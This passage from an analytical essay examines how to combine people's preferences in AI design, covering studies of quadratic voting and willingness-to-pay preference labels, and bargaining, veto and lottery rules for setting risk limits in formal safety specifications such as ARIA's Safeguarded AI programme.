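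We also can't tell from the averages which option won, because they count every participant equally, even in the arms where some people had far more tokens. In the quadratic arm with unequal tokens, six of the 30 participants would have held 80 per cent of the tokens, and the option they favoured could have won even if it came last in the table. Sharma and colleagues attribute a narrower gap between user feedback and emotions in the unequal arms to the influence of the people with more tokens, but extra tokens have no effect on an average that counts everyone equally.

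Satisfaction was highest with quadratic voting and unequal tokens, and lowest with quadratic voting and equal tokens, the combination the researchers favour. The differences were small, and each participant saw only one arm of the experiment, so nobody compared the methods directly.

The regression results are more favourable to quadratic voting. On a survey item about whether the distribution of voting power would lead to unexpected outcomes, quadratic voting was associated with ratings 0.48 points higher (P = 0.013, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong about 1.3 per cent of the time), and equal tokens with ratings 0.40 points higher (P = 0.038). When the regression allowed the two features to interact, their combination was associated with a further 1.15 points (P = 0.002). Sharma and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the process.

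That reading depends on how the researchers coded the answers. In the published figure, the item is a feeling that the distribution "would not" result in an unexpected outcome, but the questionnaire in a preprint of the same paper, by Sharma and colleagues (2024), asked people whether it "can result in unexpected outcomes". The higher ratings mean fewer worries about surprises if the researchers reversed the scale before running the regression, and more worries if they did not. Equal tokens were also associated with a 0.81-point higher rating of political equality (P < 0.001). That result is easier to interpret, but it is about the distribution of tokens, not about quadratic voting.

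### A second study, on stereotypes in images

The second study, *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026), used the same four arms with 177 people from groups that AI developers often overlook. The first round had 102 participants from countries in the Global South, including Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria. The second had 75 blind people living in the United States. Participants discussed images that DALL·E had produced from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO", and whether such images should avoid gender stereotypes. They then divided their tokens among four options: keeping the current model, using additional information about the user, tracking and applying the user's preferences, and adding specific flags or tags to requests.

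| Round and arm | Current model | User information | Tracked preferences | Flags and tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South: quadratic, equal | 16.3% | 16.0% | 32.2% | 25.8% |
| Global South: quadratic, unequal | 9.0% | 14.9% | 33.6% | 26.5% |
| Global South: weighted, equal | 14.8% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 21.0% |
| Global South: weighted, unequal | 11.3% | 28.0% | 30.1% | 23.4% |
| Blind US users: quadratic, equal | 12.1% | 21.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
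| Blind US users: quadratic, unequal | 10.8% | 21.0% | 32.1% | 34.4% |
| Blind US users: weighted, equal | 5.3% | 17.7% | 36.3% | 40.7% |
| Blind US users: weighted, unequal | 10.7% | 27.8% | 38.1% | 22.3% |

In the first round, tracked preferences came first in every arm, but flags and tags came second under quadratic voting and user information came second under weighted voting. A test of all four shares together showed a difference between the methods in that round (P = 0.02), mainly because people using quadratic voting put about 11 percentage points less on user information. The same test showed no clear difference in the second round (P = 0.37). Only the arm with weighted voting and unequal tokens had a different favourite in that round, and it had just 18 participants.

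The two groups of voters could have had identical preferences and still produced different token shares in the table, because they voted under different rules. Under quadratic voting, someone who cares three times as much about one question as about another should put nine times as many tokens on it, as in Example B. Under weighted voting, the same person might divide her tokens three to one, or put them all on the question she cares about most.

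If people instead divide their tokens in proportion to how much they care, quadratic voting understates their intensity. Suppose each person in Example B has 10 tokens and puts 7.5 on the question she cares about more and 2.5 on the other. Under quadratic voting, she casts 2.74 votes on the first and 1.58 on the second, and the recordings constraint passes by 110 to 95 instead of 120 to 60. A cubic price causes the same distortion when people buy votes strategically. Under weighted voting, the constraint passes by 300 to 150, the correct ratio of two to one. Quadratic voting therefore has an advantage only if voters understand that votes increase with the square root of tokens and divide their tokens accordingly. Neither study independently measured how much participants cared, so neither can show whether participants did this.

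Participants' ratings of the process were mixed. Quadratic voting was associated with higher ratings for fairness (0.39 points, P = 0.037) and perhaps political equality (0.26 points, P = 0.058). It was associated with lower ratings for participatory democracy (0.22 points, P = 0.044) and civil liberties (0.20 points, P = 0.022), and perhaps for liberal democracy (0.21 points, P = 0.059). This last result runs opposite to the debate-video study, in which, according to its abstract, quadratic voting reinforced perceptions of liberal democracy. The researchers tested many ratings, and with many tests a few results will usually fall below P = 0.05 by chance.

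### The missing comparison with majority rule

Both papers claim that quadratic voting gave marginalised people significantly more influence over AI design than one person, one vote would have. Neither study can support this, because neither had a one-person-one-vote arm. Weighted voting is a poor substitute for that arm, since it also lets people put more weight on what they care about. The experiments compare two ways of expressing intensity, so they don't measure how much is lost by ignoring it.

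A direct test would give another group of participants one vote each and compare the winners. Researchers could also approximate this with the existing ballots by counting the option each person spent the most tokens on as their vote. If the same option won under both counts, intensity made no difference to the result. If the winners differed, researchers could check whether the option that won on tokens was backed by a minority who cared more. The result would still be hypothetical, because people might vote differently if they could choose only one option.

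The choice of questions makes a large effect unlikely. Participants in nearly every arm put few tokens on keeping the current model, and the other options were mostly improvements that a developer could combine. Someone who wanted more facts in a summary lost little if the model described the speakers' emotions instead, much less than the 40 in Example A would lose. A better test of the case for intensity would use a constraint that some people badly want and others mildly oppose. It would also involve developers who had promised to follow the result, since several participants in both studies doubted that developers would act on their votes.

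Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that quadratic voting may give small groups more influence than their share of the population justifies. Whether that is a fault depends on the argument about political equality, but the experiment could have measured the extra influence by including a majority-rule arm.

### What comparisons between responses leave out

Developers of language models routinely show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to produce responses more like the preferred ones. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that this collects the wrong kind of information because the answers are ordinal. They rank the two responses without showing how much better one is, and a developer choosing between two models needs to know how large each one's improvements are.

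The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose one version of a home assistant gives the correct dose of a medicine but writes a clumsy birthday message, and another writes a good message but gets the dose wrong. Two developers both prefer the correct dose to the wrong one, and the good message to the clumsy one. The first developer cares more about the dose and so prefers the first version, while the second cares more about the message and prefers the second version. They give identical answers when asked about one prompt at a time, so any training method that uses only those answers must choose the same version for both, which will be wrong for one of them. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the developers would still agree about every prompt. Majority rule also discards information about how much each person cares in Example B.

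Standard training methods try to recover intensity from how often people choose each response. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, says that if one response is better by an amount *d*, people choose it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

*d* is about 1.1 if people choose it 75 per cent of the time and about 4.6 if they choose it 99 per cent of the time. Whitfill and Slocum object that people may be just as consistent about a trivial improvement as about a vital one. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected response whether the error is an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, so the formula rates the two corrections as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, which is not enough to estimate a frequency.

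### Asking labellers what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, some undergraduates and some freelancers, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The labellers compared pairs of responses and stated their willingness to pay, meaning the most they would be happy to spend to get the better response. In part of the dataset, they instead compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1. The labellers reported that these judgements took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than simply choosing a response.

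Some of the labellers' figures were easy to understand. One labeller put the improvement at 6.34 when one response fully answered a question about data structures and the other was the error message "#NAME?". The figure was 0.13 for two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one of which was more formal and informative.

A model trained on these willingness-to-pay figures predicted labellers' figures on new examples with 55.92 per cent less squared error than a model trained only on their choices. This is good evidence that the figures are not just noise, since noise can't be predicted. It is weaker evidence that they measure how much an improvement matters, because only the first model had trained on the kind of answer both had to predict.

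The most relevant experiment tested whether labellers' stated willingness to pay matched their overall judgements. Whitfill and Slocum constructed pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could say which model she preferred as a whole. They compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method of training on choices, with a version that uses willingness to pay. In 401 trials, the willingness-to-pay version favoured the labeller's preferred model 90 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for DPO. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, it did so 92 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for DPO. These figures add up to more than 100 because both methods counted as correct when the labeller was indifferent. So when a person has several concerns, adding up how much she says each one matters predicts her overall choice better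 than the standard method does.

Training a full chatbot, the small open model Mistral-7B, gave more modest results. Its performance depended on what the researchers measured.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
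| The same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The new method got about as many comparisons right as the other method, but it did better on those that mattered more to the labellers and worse on style, as one would expect if it gave up small improvements for large ones. The Arena-Hard result is a relative gain of about 55 per cent, but both models lost more than nine times out of ten. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods differed by less than half a percentage point. A separate experiment with simulated preferences found a 50 per cent higher average score, but the intensities came from the same kind of automatic scorer, so they contained no human error.

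### From one developer to many users

Whitfill and Slocum's theory has a single preference, which they interpret as the developer's and which the labellers help estimate. They say explicitly that they are not combining the preferences of different people. If the developer were the manufacturer in Example A and wanted to sell recordings, better information about the intensity of its preferences would produce an assistant that sold recordings more reliably.

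The same method would give a different result if the labellers were the 100 users, each speaking for herself. Suppose 40 choose a response that keeps a recording private and 60 choose one that passes it on. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives privacy a score of ln(40/60), or about −0.41, and the model learns to pass recordings on. On a single question like this, standard training on choices amounts to majority rule, because the sign of the score depends only on which side has more people.

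With willingness to pay, the score that minimises the squared error is the average of people's answers. If 40 people would each pay $3 for privacy and 60 would each pay $1 against it, the average is (40 × 3 − 60 × 1)/100, or 60 cents in favour of privacy, and the model learns to keep recordings private. The average has the same sign as the total, so on a single question the method gives the utilitarian result, with dollars as the common scale. It would therefore face the same objection about wealth as paid quadratic voting.

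Whitfill and Slocum reduce this problem by dividing each labeller's figures by their standard deviation. If one labeller answers $1, $2 and $6 and another answers $10, $20 and $60, the division makes the two sets identical. This is harmless for a single developer, because the unit of one person's utility is arbitrary. Between people, it is a moral choice about whose answers to scale up, like the equal scales in relative utilitarianism. The second labeller may be ten times as rich or care ten times as much, and the division removes the difference either way. In Example B, the rescaled figures would favour only the recordings constraint, as quadratic voting with equal credits does.

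The effect of rescaling also depends on which questions each person answers. Each example in the training data came from one labeller. If a labeller had received mostly medical questions and given most of them large figures, the division would have shrunk her answers, and a dangerous mistake would have counted for less than if someone with easier questions had judged it.

Several labellers judged the same small set of examples and agreed only about 67 per cent of the time. The other third is error if they are all estimating one developer's preference, and averaging is a sensible way to reduce it. But if they are expressing their own preferences, some of it is real disagreement, which averaging settles in favour of some labellers over others.

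Real users would also have a reason to exaggerate. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers only to state what they would pay, and cite earlier research which found that hypothetical and real payments usually do not differ much. But the labellers received an hourly wage and had no stake in how the model turned out. In Example A, if each of the 60 claimed $3 instead of $1, the average would move to 60 cents against privacy, and none of them would have to pay anything. As under the Nash solution, rescaling would cancel an exaggeration only if someone applied it equally to every question.

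## Bargaining over formal safety specifications, 2024 to 2026

A safety specification must state exactly what an AI system may do, whereas a developer can train a chatbot on people's average preferences without deciding this. In October 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, asked researchers how people who disagree should settle the terms of a specification.

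### ARIA's call and what came of it

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) is a call for proposals within a £59 million programme of the same name. Under the original plan, people and AI systems would write a mathematical model of something like a power grid and a specification of what must not happen to it. An AI system would propose how to run the grid, and a verifier would check a proof that the proposal met the specification. ARIA called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

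A proof of this kind cannot show whether the specification was a good choice. ARIA therefore offered £3.4 million to two to six teams, for up to 18 months from March 2025, to work on the social side of the programme. One of the open problems it listed was which "social choice mechanisms or quantitative bargaining solutions" could best handle irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. It hoped for results the programme could use directly, such as mathematical theories that supply problems for training the verifier.

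Voting on a specification clause by clause can go wrong even when preference intensity plays no part. The call cites *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024), which mentions that naive ways of combining people's judgements can produce logically inconsistent conclusions. Suppose a grid is short of power, so its controller must buy emergency supplies, disconnect some homes or let the frequency drift out of its safe range. Three people vote on whether to forbid each option. Each wants to forbid a different two, so all three prohibitions pass two to one, and the verifier would reject every possible controller.

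ARIA funded six teams. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page on them, they work on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI developers, verification that protects privacy, public deliberation, and the aggregation of safety preferences. The last project, ASPAI, led by the computer scientist Markus Brill, is the closest to the bargaining problem. By September 2026, ARIA-funded researchers had produced at least two papers on that problem, one about collective consent and one about finding a risk that everyone accepts. Both are mainly mathematical, and neither uses a Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its main rule.

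In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis from May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann explained that AI had advanced faster than expected and that ARIA had moved £18 million from training specialised models to building verification tools. Ammann still asks for quantitative bargaining solutions, now including cases where information about people's preferences is partial or uncertain. But according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems such as grids and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA had also expected to open a £1 million second phase of the social research around late 2026, but its *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists only a cybersecurity call as open. A trial of a bargained specification on a real grid therefore looks unlikely before the programme ends in 2027.

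### A risk limit for a grid controller

Ammann says a specification could be an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Suppose three stakeholders must set such a limit for an AI that controls a power grid. Let *p* be the maximum permitted increase in the annual probability of a regional blackout, in chances per 10,000. A looser limit lets the AI run the grid closer to its capacity, which makes electricity cheaper, although each loosening saves less than the one before.

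The stakeholders are a hospital, a residents' association and the company that operates the grid. Compared with not deploying the AI, their gains are:

- hospital: 4√*p* − *p*
- residents: 10√*p* − *p*
- operator: 20√*p* − *p*.

The first term is the benefit of cheaper electricity and the second is the expected loss from blackouts. All the numbers are invented, and each stakeholder's unit is arbitrary. The next table shows the gains at several limits.

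| Limit *p* | Hospital | Residents | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 20.3 | 48.6 |
| 16 | 0 | 24 | 64 |
| 25 | −5 | 25 | 75 |
| 100 | −60 | 0 | 100 |

Each stakeholder gains most when √*p* is half its coefficient, so the ideal limit is 4 for the hospital, 25 for the residents and 100 for the operator.

If each stakeholder names a limit and the group takes the median, the result is 25. Majority rule gives the same result, because the residents and the operator would vote for 25 over any stricter limit, and the residents and the hospital would vote for it over any looser one. But the hospital would rather have no AI at all than a limit of 25.

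A unanimity rule permits only limits that everybody would accept over no deployment. The hospital's gain falls to zero at 16, while the residents would accept limits up to 100 and the operator up to 400, so the loosest limit with unanimous support is 16. This limit protects the hospital from a loss but gives it no gain, because the operator and residents keep gaining as the limit loosens to that point.

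The Nash solution maximises the product of the three gains. Writing *q* for √*p*, the product is *q*³(4 − *q*)(10 − *q*)(20 − *q*). It is largest where

3/*q* = 1/(4 − *q*) + 1/(10 − *q*) + 1/(20 − *q*),

which gives *q* ≈ 2.84 and a limit of about 8. The hospital keeps most of the gain it would have had at its ideal limit. The Nash solution protects it because a looser limit would take away a large share of its gain, not because it cares more than the others.

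### If the AI will be deployed anyway

All this assumed that the operator cannot deploy the AI without an agreement. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) describes the disagreement point as a fallback that a designer must specify "and usually leaves implicit". Suppose instead that the operator may deploy the AI without a limit and would run it at the operator's ideal risk of 100. The operator would then refuse any other limit, and the hospital would lose 60 under both the Nash solution and a unanimity rule.

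The operator has a reason to negotiate only if the unregulated outcome is also bad for it. Competition from rival suppliers might push the risk to 225, where the gains are −165, −75 and 75. All three would then prefer some limit, and the Nash solution is about 67.

| If they fail to agree | Median vote | Nash solution | Limits everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 25 | 8 | Up to 16 |
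| Deployment at a risk of 100 | 25 | 100 | Only 100 |
| Deployment at a risk of 225 | 25 | 67 | 25 to 225 |

The utilities are the same in every row, but bargaining gives the hospital more protection than the median vote in the first row and much less in the other two. Bargaining over an AI constraint is therefore a good way to protect a minority only if a regulator or someone else can stop the deployment until the parties agree. When nobody can stop it, the median vote has the advantage of not depending on the fallback.

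### Collective consent

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line*, their ASPAI paper on collective consent, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should permit, leaving somebody else to choose among them later. Each voter reports a utility for every option and marks the options she finds acceptable. She must accept every option above some utility level and none below it. A rule then turns these reports into a list of permitted options, which may include every option or none.

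The paper gives three reasons to leave an option off the list: too few people accept it, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a decisively better option exists. The first reason leads to a simple threshold, such as acceptance by half the voters. For the second, Dong and colleagues adapt an idea by the economist Hervé Moulin into what they call the disapproval veto core. A group can veto an option if every member finds it unacceptable and ranks it low enough, and smaller groups must rank it lower. For example, 40 per cent of voters can veto an unacceptable option if they all prefer more than 60 per cent of the options to it, while 10 per cent of voters must all prefer more than 90 per cent of the options to it.

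Their main theorem about this rule is that any rule meeting four conditions must exclude at least everything that the disapproval veto core excludes. The rule must be able to name a group responsible for each exclusion, and whether a group can veto an option must depend only on its own members' reports. A minority in a completely polarised electorate must be able to veto a share of the options in proportion to its size, and a veto must still stand if the group's members come to like the vetoed option less relative to others.

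The disapproval veto core can still permit an option that most voters find unacceptable if they don't agree on enough alternatives. The approval-weighted veto core corrects this by comparing the number of objectors with the number of voters who accept the option, instead of with the whole electorate. Dong and colleagues prove that if *s* of the *n* voters object and the rest accept, the objectors can veto a share *s*/(*n* − *s*) of the options, for groups up to half the electorate. They also prove that every surviving option is acceptable to at least half the voters. The next table compares the two rules for 100 voters.

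| Voters who object | Share they can veto under the disapproval veto core | Under the approval-weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11% |
| 25 | 25% | 33% |
| 40 | 40% | 67% |
| 50 | 50% | 100% |

In Example B, suppose each person accepts the packages that are worth at least 3 to them. The 40 find "neither" unacceptable and prefer all three other packages to it, so they can veto it. The 60 can veto "both" for the same reason. Nobody accepts "purchases only", and both rules exclude it too. That leaves the compromise of adopting only the recordings constraint.

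Example A has two options, sharing recordings or a ban, and each side finds the other's option unacceptable. The disapproval veto core permits only sharing. To veto it, the 40 who favour the ban would have to prefer more than 60 per cent of the options to it, and they prefer only half. Under the approval-weighted version, the 40 can veto sharing and the 60 can veto the ban, so society consents to neither. The manufacturer would have to offer something else, such as a partial constraint.

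The veto rules produce these results using only each person's ranking and the line between acceptable and unacceptable options. That line is a rough substitute for intensity, because if the 40 disliked sharing but could put up with it, they would mark it acceptable and lose their veto. This is close to Dahl's original concern about a minority that loses something it cannot bear to lose, and it doesn't require comparing utilities between people.

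It also gives people a reason to reject things they find acceptable. If the 60 in Example B rejected everything except "neither", the approval-weighted version would permit nothing, and the outcome would depend on what happens without an agreement. Dong and colleagues assume voters are truthful and leave strategic voting to later research.

In the grid example, the hospital finds limits above 16 unacceptable, while the residents and the operator accept everything up to 100. If the possible limits run from 0 to 100, the approval-weighted version lets the hospital veto limits above 50. But if somebody extends the list to 400, the hospital can no longer veto anything below 100 by itself, because the added limits count as options it likes even less. For their third reason for exclusion, Dong and colleagues add a rule that permits only the options acceptable to everyone, when such options exist.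 Combined with the approval-weighted veto core, this rule leaves the limits from 0 to 16, whichever list the stakeholders start from.

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five collections of data about elections, kidney allocation, self-driving cars, AI responses and simulated voters. In one collection, people had ranked four AI responses to each of 319 ethical prompts. A simple majority threshold permitted responses that a minority should have been able to veto in 50 of the 319 cases. A rule that compared average utility with the average acceptable level did the same in 12 of those cases, and in 27 of 60 cases about kidneys. So adding up intensities did not reliably protect cohesive minorities. However, the tests measured protection using the disapproval veto core itself, so both veto cores were bound to score perfectly. The tests show that the principles often conflict in realistic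 data, but not that people would prefer the new rules.

### Lotteries that everyone accepts

The other ARIA-funded paper, *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), proposes a method that needs even less information from stakeholders. They see possible deployments and answer only "accept" or "reject". A deployment can be a lottery over several options. For example, a company might send 90 per cent of its traffic to a powerful but riskier model and 10 per cent to a more robust one. Each stakeholder accepts a lottery if its expected utility reaches a personal minimum. The method finds a lottery that everyone accepts or proves that none exists.

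One of their examples has three stakeholders and three options.

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

No single option is acceptable to all three stakeholders, but they all accept a lottery with a 25 per cent chance of option 1, a 60 per cent chance of option 2 and a 15 per cent chance of option 3. The lottery gives them 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32.

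The organisers don't see the numbers in the table, so they infer what they need from the stakeholders' answers. The first stakeholder accepts option 1 and rejects option 3. The organisers offer her different lotteries between the two and find that she starts to accept when option 1 has a 50 per cent chance. Her minimum is therefore halfway between her values for the two options. With a few more turning points like this, the organisers can work out exactly which lotteries she would accept.

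In the basic method, the organisers propose a lottery and ask each stakeholder whether they accept it. When somebody rejects it, the organisers work out that person's turning points and look for a new lottery that satisfies everyone they have studied so far. They continue until everyone accepts or no lottery is left. With *n* stakeholders, *m* options and values measured in steps of size ε, the number of questions grows no faster than *n*² + *nm* log(1/ε). Choo and colleagues prove that any method that is always correct needs more questions as the number of stakeholders grows, essentially because any of them might be the one who refuses, so a city's residents would need representatives.

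The turning points reveal the relative sizes of each person's own gaps, so the method captures intensity only within each person. Choo and colleagues point out that it needs no comparison between people. A stakeholder with a thousand times as much to lose therefore has the same veto as one who is slightly inconvenienced. As in other unanimous bargaining, anyone can also hold out by claiming a higher minimum than she really has.

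A proof that no acceptable lottery exists can still be useful, because engineers then know to develop a safer option instead of searching for a compromise. Falling back on something like majority support is not easy, however. Choo and colleagues show that finding the lottery that the largest number of stakeholders accept is computationally hard in general, even when the organisers know everyone's utilities.

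A safety lottery can also have an acceptable average risk while exposing some people only to the riskier option. If the riskier grid controller ran on nine days out of ten, the hospital might accept the average risk, but a patient on a ventilator only during those nine days would get no benefit from the tenth. A lottery is easier to defend when the same people are exposed to both options and can recover from a failure.

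### AI systems as social choice functions

Both of these methods make a decision before deployment. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose to treat the deployed AI system itself as a voting rule. They write it as

*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*,

where *X* is the situation, *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are what the stakeholders say they want, and *Y* is what the system does. For the grid controller, *X* might be tomorrow's weather and demand, and *Y* a plan for running the power stations.

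Conditions like May's then become tests. One is participation, which requires that nobody get a worse result by stating her preferences. An auditor could run the system with and without the hospital's statement and count how often the statement left the hospital worse off. Another test compares the result with what the system would have done if it had ignored everyone. These tests can show that a system misuses the information people gave it, but somebody still has to choose how to combine that information.

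Bachmann and colleagues say little about intensity. They doubt that every stakeholder should count equally, because an AI system may affect some much more than others. They write that a fair sequence of decisions would ideally take intensities into account, but they don't say how to measure them. For numerical limits, they suggest procedures based on the median, which reduce the influence of outliers and strategic voters. They also exclude the company that controls the system from the list of stakeholders. In the grid example, excluding the operator lowers the Nash limit from 8 to 6.25 and makes any limit from 4 to 25 a median.

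### Wealth, industry blocs and catastrophic losses

An AI developer or operator can usually pay more for a decision than the people it affects. Suppose the three stakeholders buy votes to choose between limits of 25 and 100. The stricter limit is worth 55 to the hospital and 25 to the residents, and the looser one is worth 25 to the operator. If the units are comparable, the stricter limit should win by 80 to 25. But if a pound matters four times as much to the hospital and the residents as it does to the operator, the looser limit wins by 25 votes to 20.

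Equal voice credits solve this problem, and the stricter limit then wins by two to one, but intensity no longer matters because there is only one vote. ARIA's interest in "societal risk curves" suggests a way to make intensity count again. Nuclear and aviation regulators use these curves to set how often accidents may happen according to how many people they kill, so a single specification contains several limits. Suppose the stakeholders vote separately on strict limits for regional blackouts and for short local power cuts. The hospital and the residents each gain 3 from the first and 1 from the second, while the operator loses 1 from the first and 3 from the second. Majority rule adopts both strict limits. With 10 credits each, the stakeholders adopt the strict limit on blackouts by 6 votes to 1 and reject the one on short cuts by 3 to 2. The operator is the intense minority here, so people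 who want to count intensity have to accept that it will sometimes help industry.

Even if every participant gets equal credits, a company can gain influence by entering the negotiations as several participants. If three more operators with the same preferences join, the median limit rises from 25 to 100. The Nash limit rises only from 8 to about 11, because the hospital would still refuse anything above 16. Subsidiaries could have the same effect as false accounts, and separate companies could vote alike without a secret agreement. The residents' association may represent a million people but have only one vote. Organisers could limit this by giving each affected group one budget, however many organisations represent it, but they would then have to decide who belongs to which group and how much each group should count.

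Industry can gain more by coordinating on what happens if negotiations fail. If the operators persuade a regulator that they will deploy the AI with or without an agreement, the Nash limit can rise from 8 to 67 or 100. They may do this by announcing that they will move to another country, without recruiting anyone or buying votes.

The hardest objection is that people who fear a catastrophe and people who want cheaper or more convenient services have no common scale for the strength of their preferences. Suppose the hospital reports that a blackout would be 1,000 times as bad as in the earlier formula, so its gain becomes 4√*p* − 1,000*p*. The next table compares several rules before and after this report. The bounded-scale rules score each stakeholder's best permitted limit as 1 and the worst as 0, then maximise the sum of the scores.

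| Rule | Limit with the original report | Limit with the extreme report |
|---|---|---|
| Median vote | 25 | 25 |
| Nash, with no deployment as the fallback | 8 | 0.00001 |
| Sum of reported utilities | 32 | 0.0003 |
| Sum on a bounded scale, with limits from 0 to 100 | 25.5 | 25.0 |
| Sum on a bounded scale, with limits from 0 to 10 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With an ordinary sum, one extreme report practically decides the result. The Nash solution does no better, because the hospital has multiplied only its losses, not its benefits. A bounded scale nearly removes the hospital's power to exaggerate. On the full range, the hospital's report makes the limit only half a unit stricter.

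*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) offers a way to avoid asking people how large their losses would be. It describes a person's ranking of a policy by the share of the space of possible policies, measured by volume, that the person considers worse. For the limits from 0 to 100, the hospital could report that a limit of 25 is better than 75 per cent of the alternatives, and the operator that it is better than 25 per cent. These percentages are comparable in that they refer to the same set of policies, but they don't measure comparable amounts of welfare. Like the vetoes in the consent rule, they also change if someone adds policies to the set.

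Because all these safeguards keep one person's loss from counting for much more than another's, they also discount a loss that really is 1,000 times as bad. If patients would die in a blackout, the hospital's extreme report might be accurate, and a limit of 25 would then be a terrible decision. Nobody can tell an honest report from an exaggerated one from the number alone. Limiting how much people can report is much safer if somebody has already excluded the outcomes that would justify an extreme report.

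### Constraints to settle before any weighing

Engineers in other industries already sort risks into three categories. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a traditional approach known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which separates risks that nothing can justify, risks that people should reduce where practicable, and risks low enough to accept without further treatment. Bargaining and quadratic voting suit the middle category, where more safety means giving up something else and people can reasonably disagree about how much to give up.

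If a regulator sets such a boundary by ruling out every limit above 10, the bounded sum falls from 25.5 to 8.5 (last row of the table), and the hospital no longer needs an extreme report to avoid a loss. The median vote falls to 10, and the Nash solution stays at 8.

There are good reasons to exclude some constraints from trade-offs. Constraints against death and other irreversible harm are one case, because nobody can compensate the victims or correct the decision afterwards. Another is constraints that protect people who have no part in the negotiations, such as patients in a neighbouring region that depends on the same grid. A third is rules that protect the decision process, such as a ban on an AI system altering its safety records or the votes about it, because a group that trades such a rule away may be unable to reverse the mistake. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds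 that harms such as discrimination and violations of privacy may be impossible to measure on the same scale as other harms.

This makes the recordings constraint a difficult case. If privacy at home is a right, the 40 in Example A should not have to show that they care three times as much as the 60. If it is an ordinary preference about a product, a vote that counts intensity makes sense. The purchases constraint is much easier to leave open, since a customer can return an unwanted purchase.

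Fixing rights first brings back Dahl's objection to Madison, that people disagree about which rights to protect and how far. Collective consent partly answers this objection, because people state what they cannot accept before anyone weighs what they would like. In the grid example, the combined consent rule permits limits up to 16, and the Nash solution could then select 8. But this sequence protects only people who take part and know their own stakes, so it can't replace legal rights for everyone else.

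Companies may accept some fixed limits willingly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that competitors may find it in their own interest to cooperate on carefully defined risk thresholds. The operator in the grid example would have an interest in cooperating if competition would otherwise push the risk to 225.

A fixed limit can also be too strict for the people it is meant to protect. At a limit of 1, the hospital would gain 3, compared with 4 at its ideal limit, and the residents and the operator would lose much more. All three would want to loosen the limit, but they could not if nobody were allowed to reopen it.
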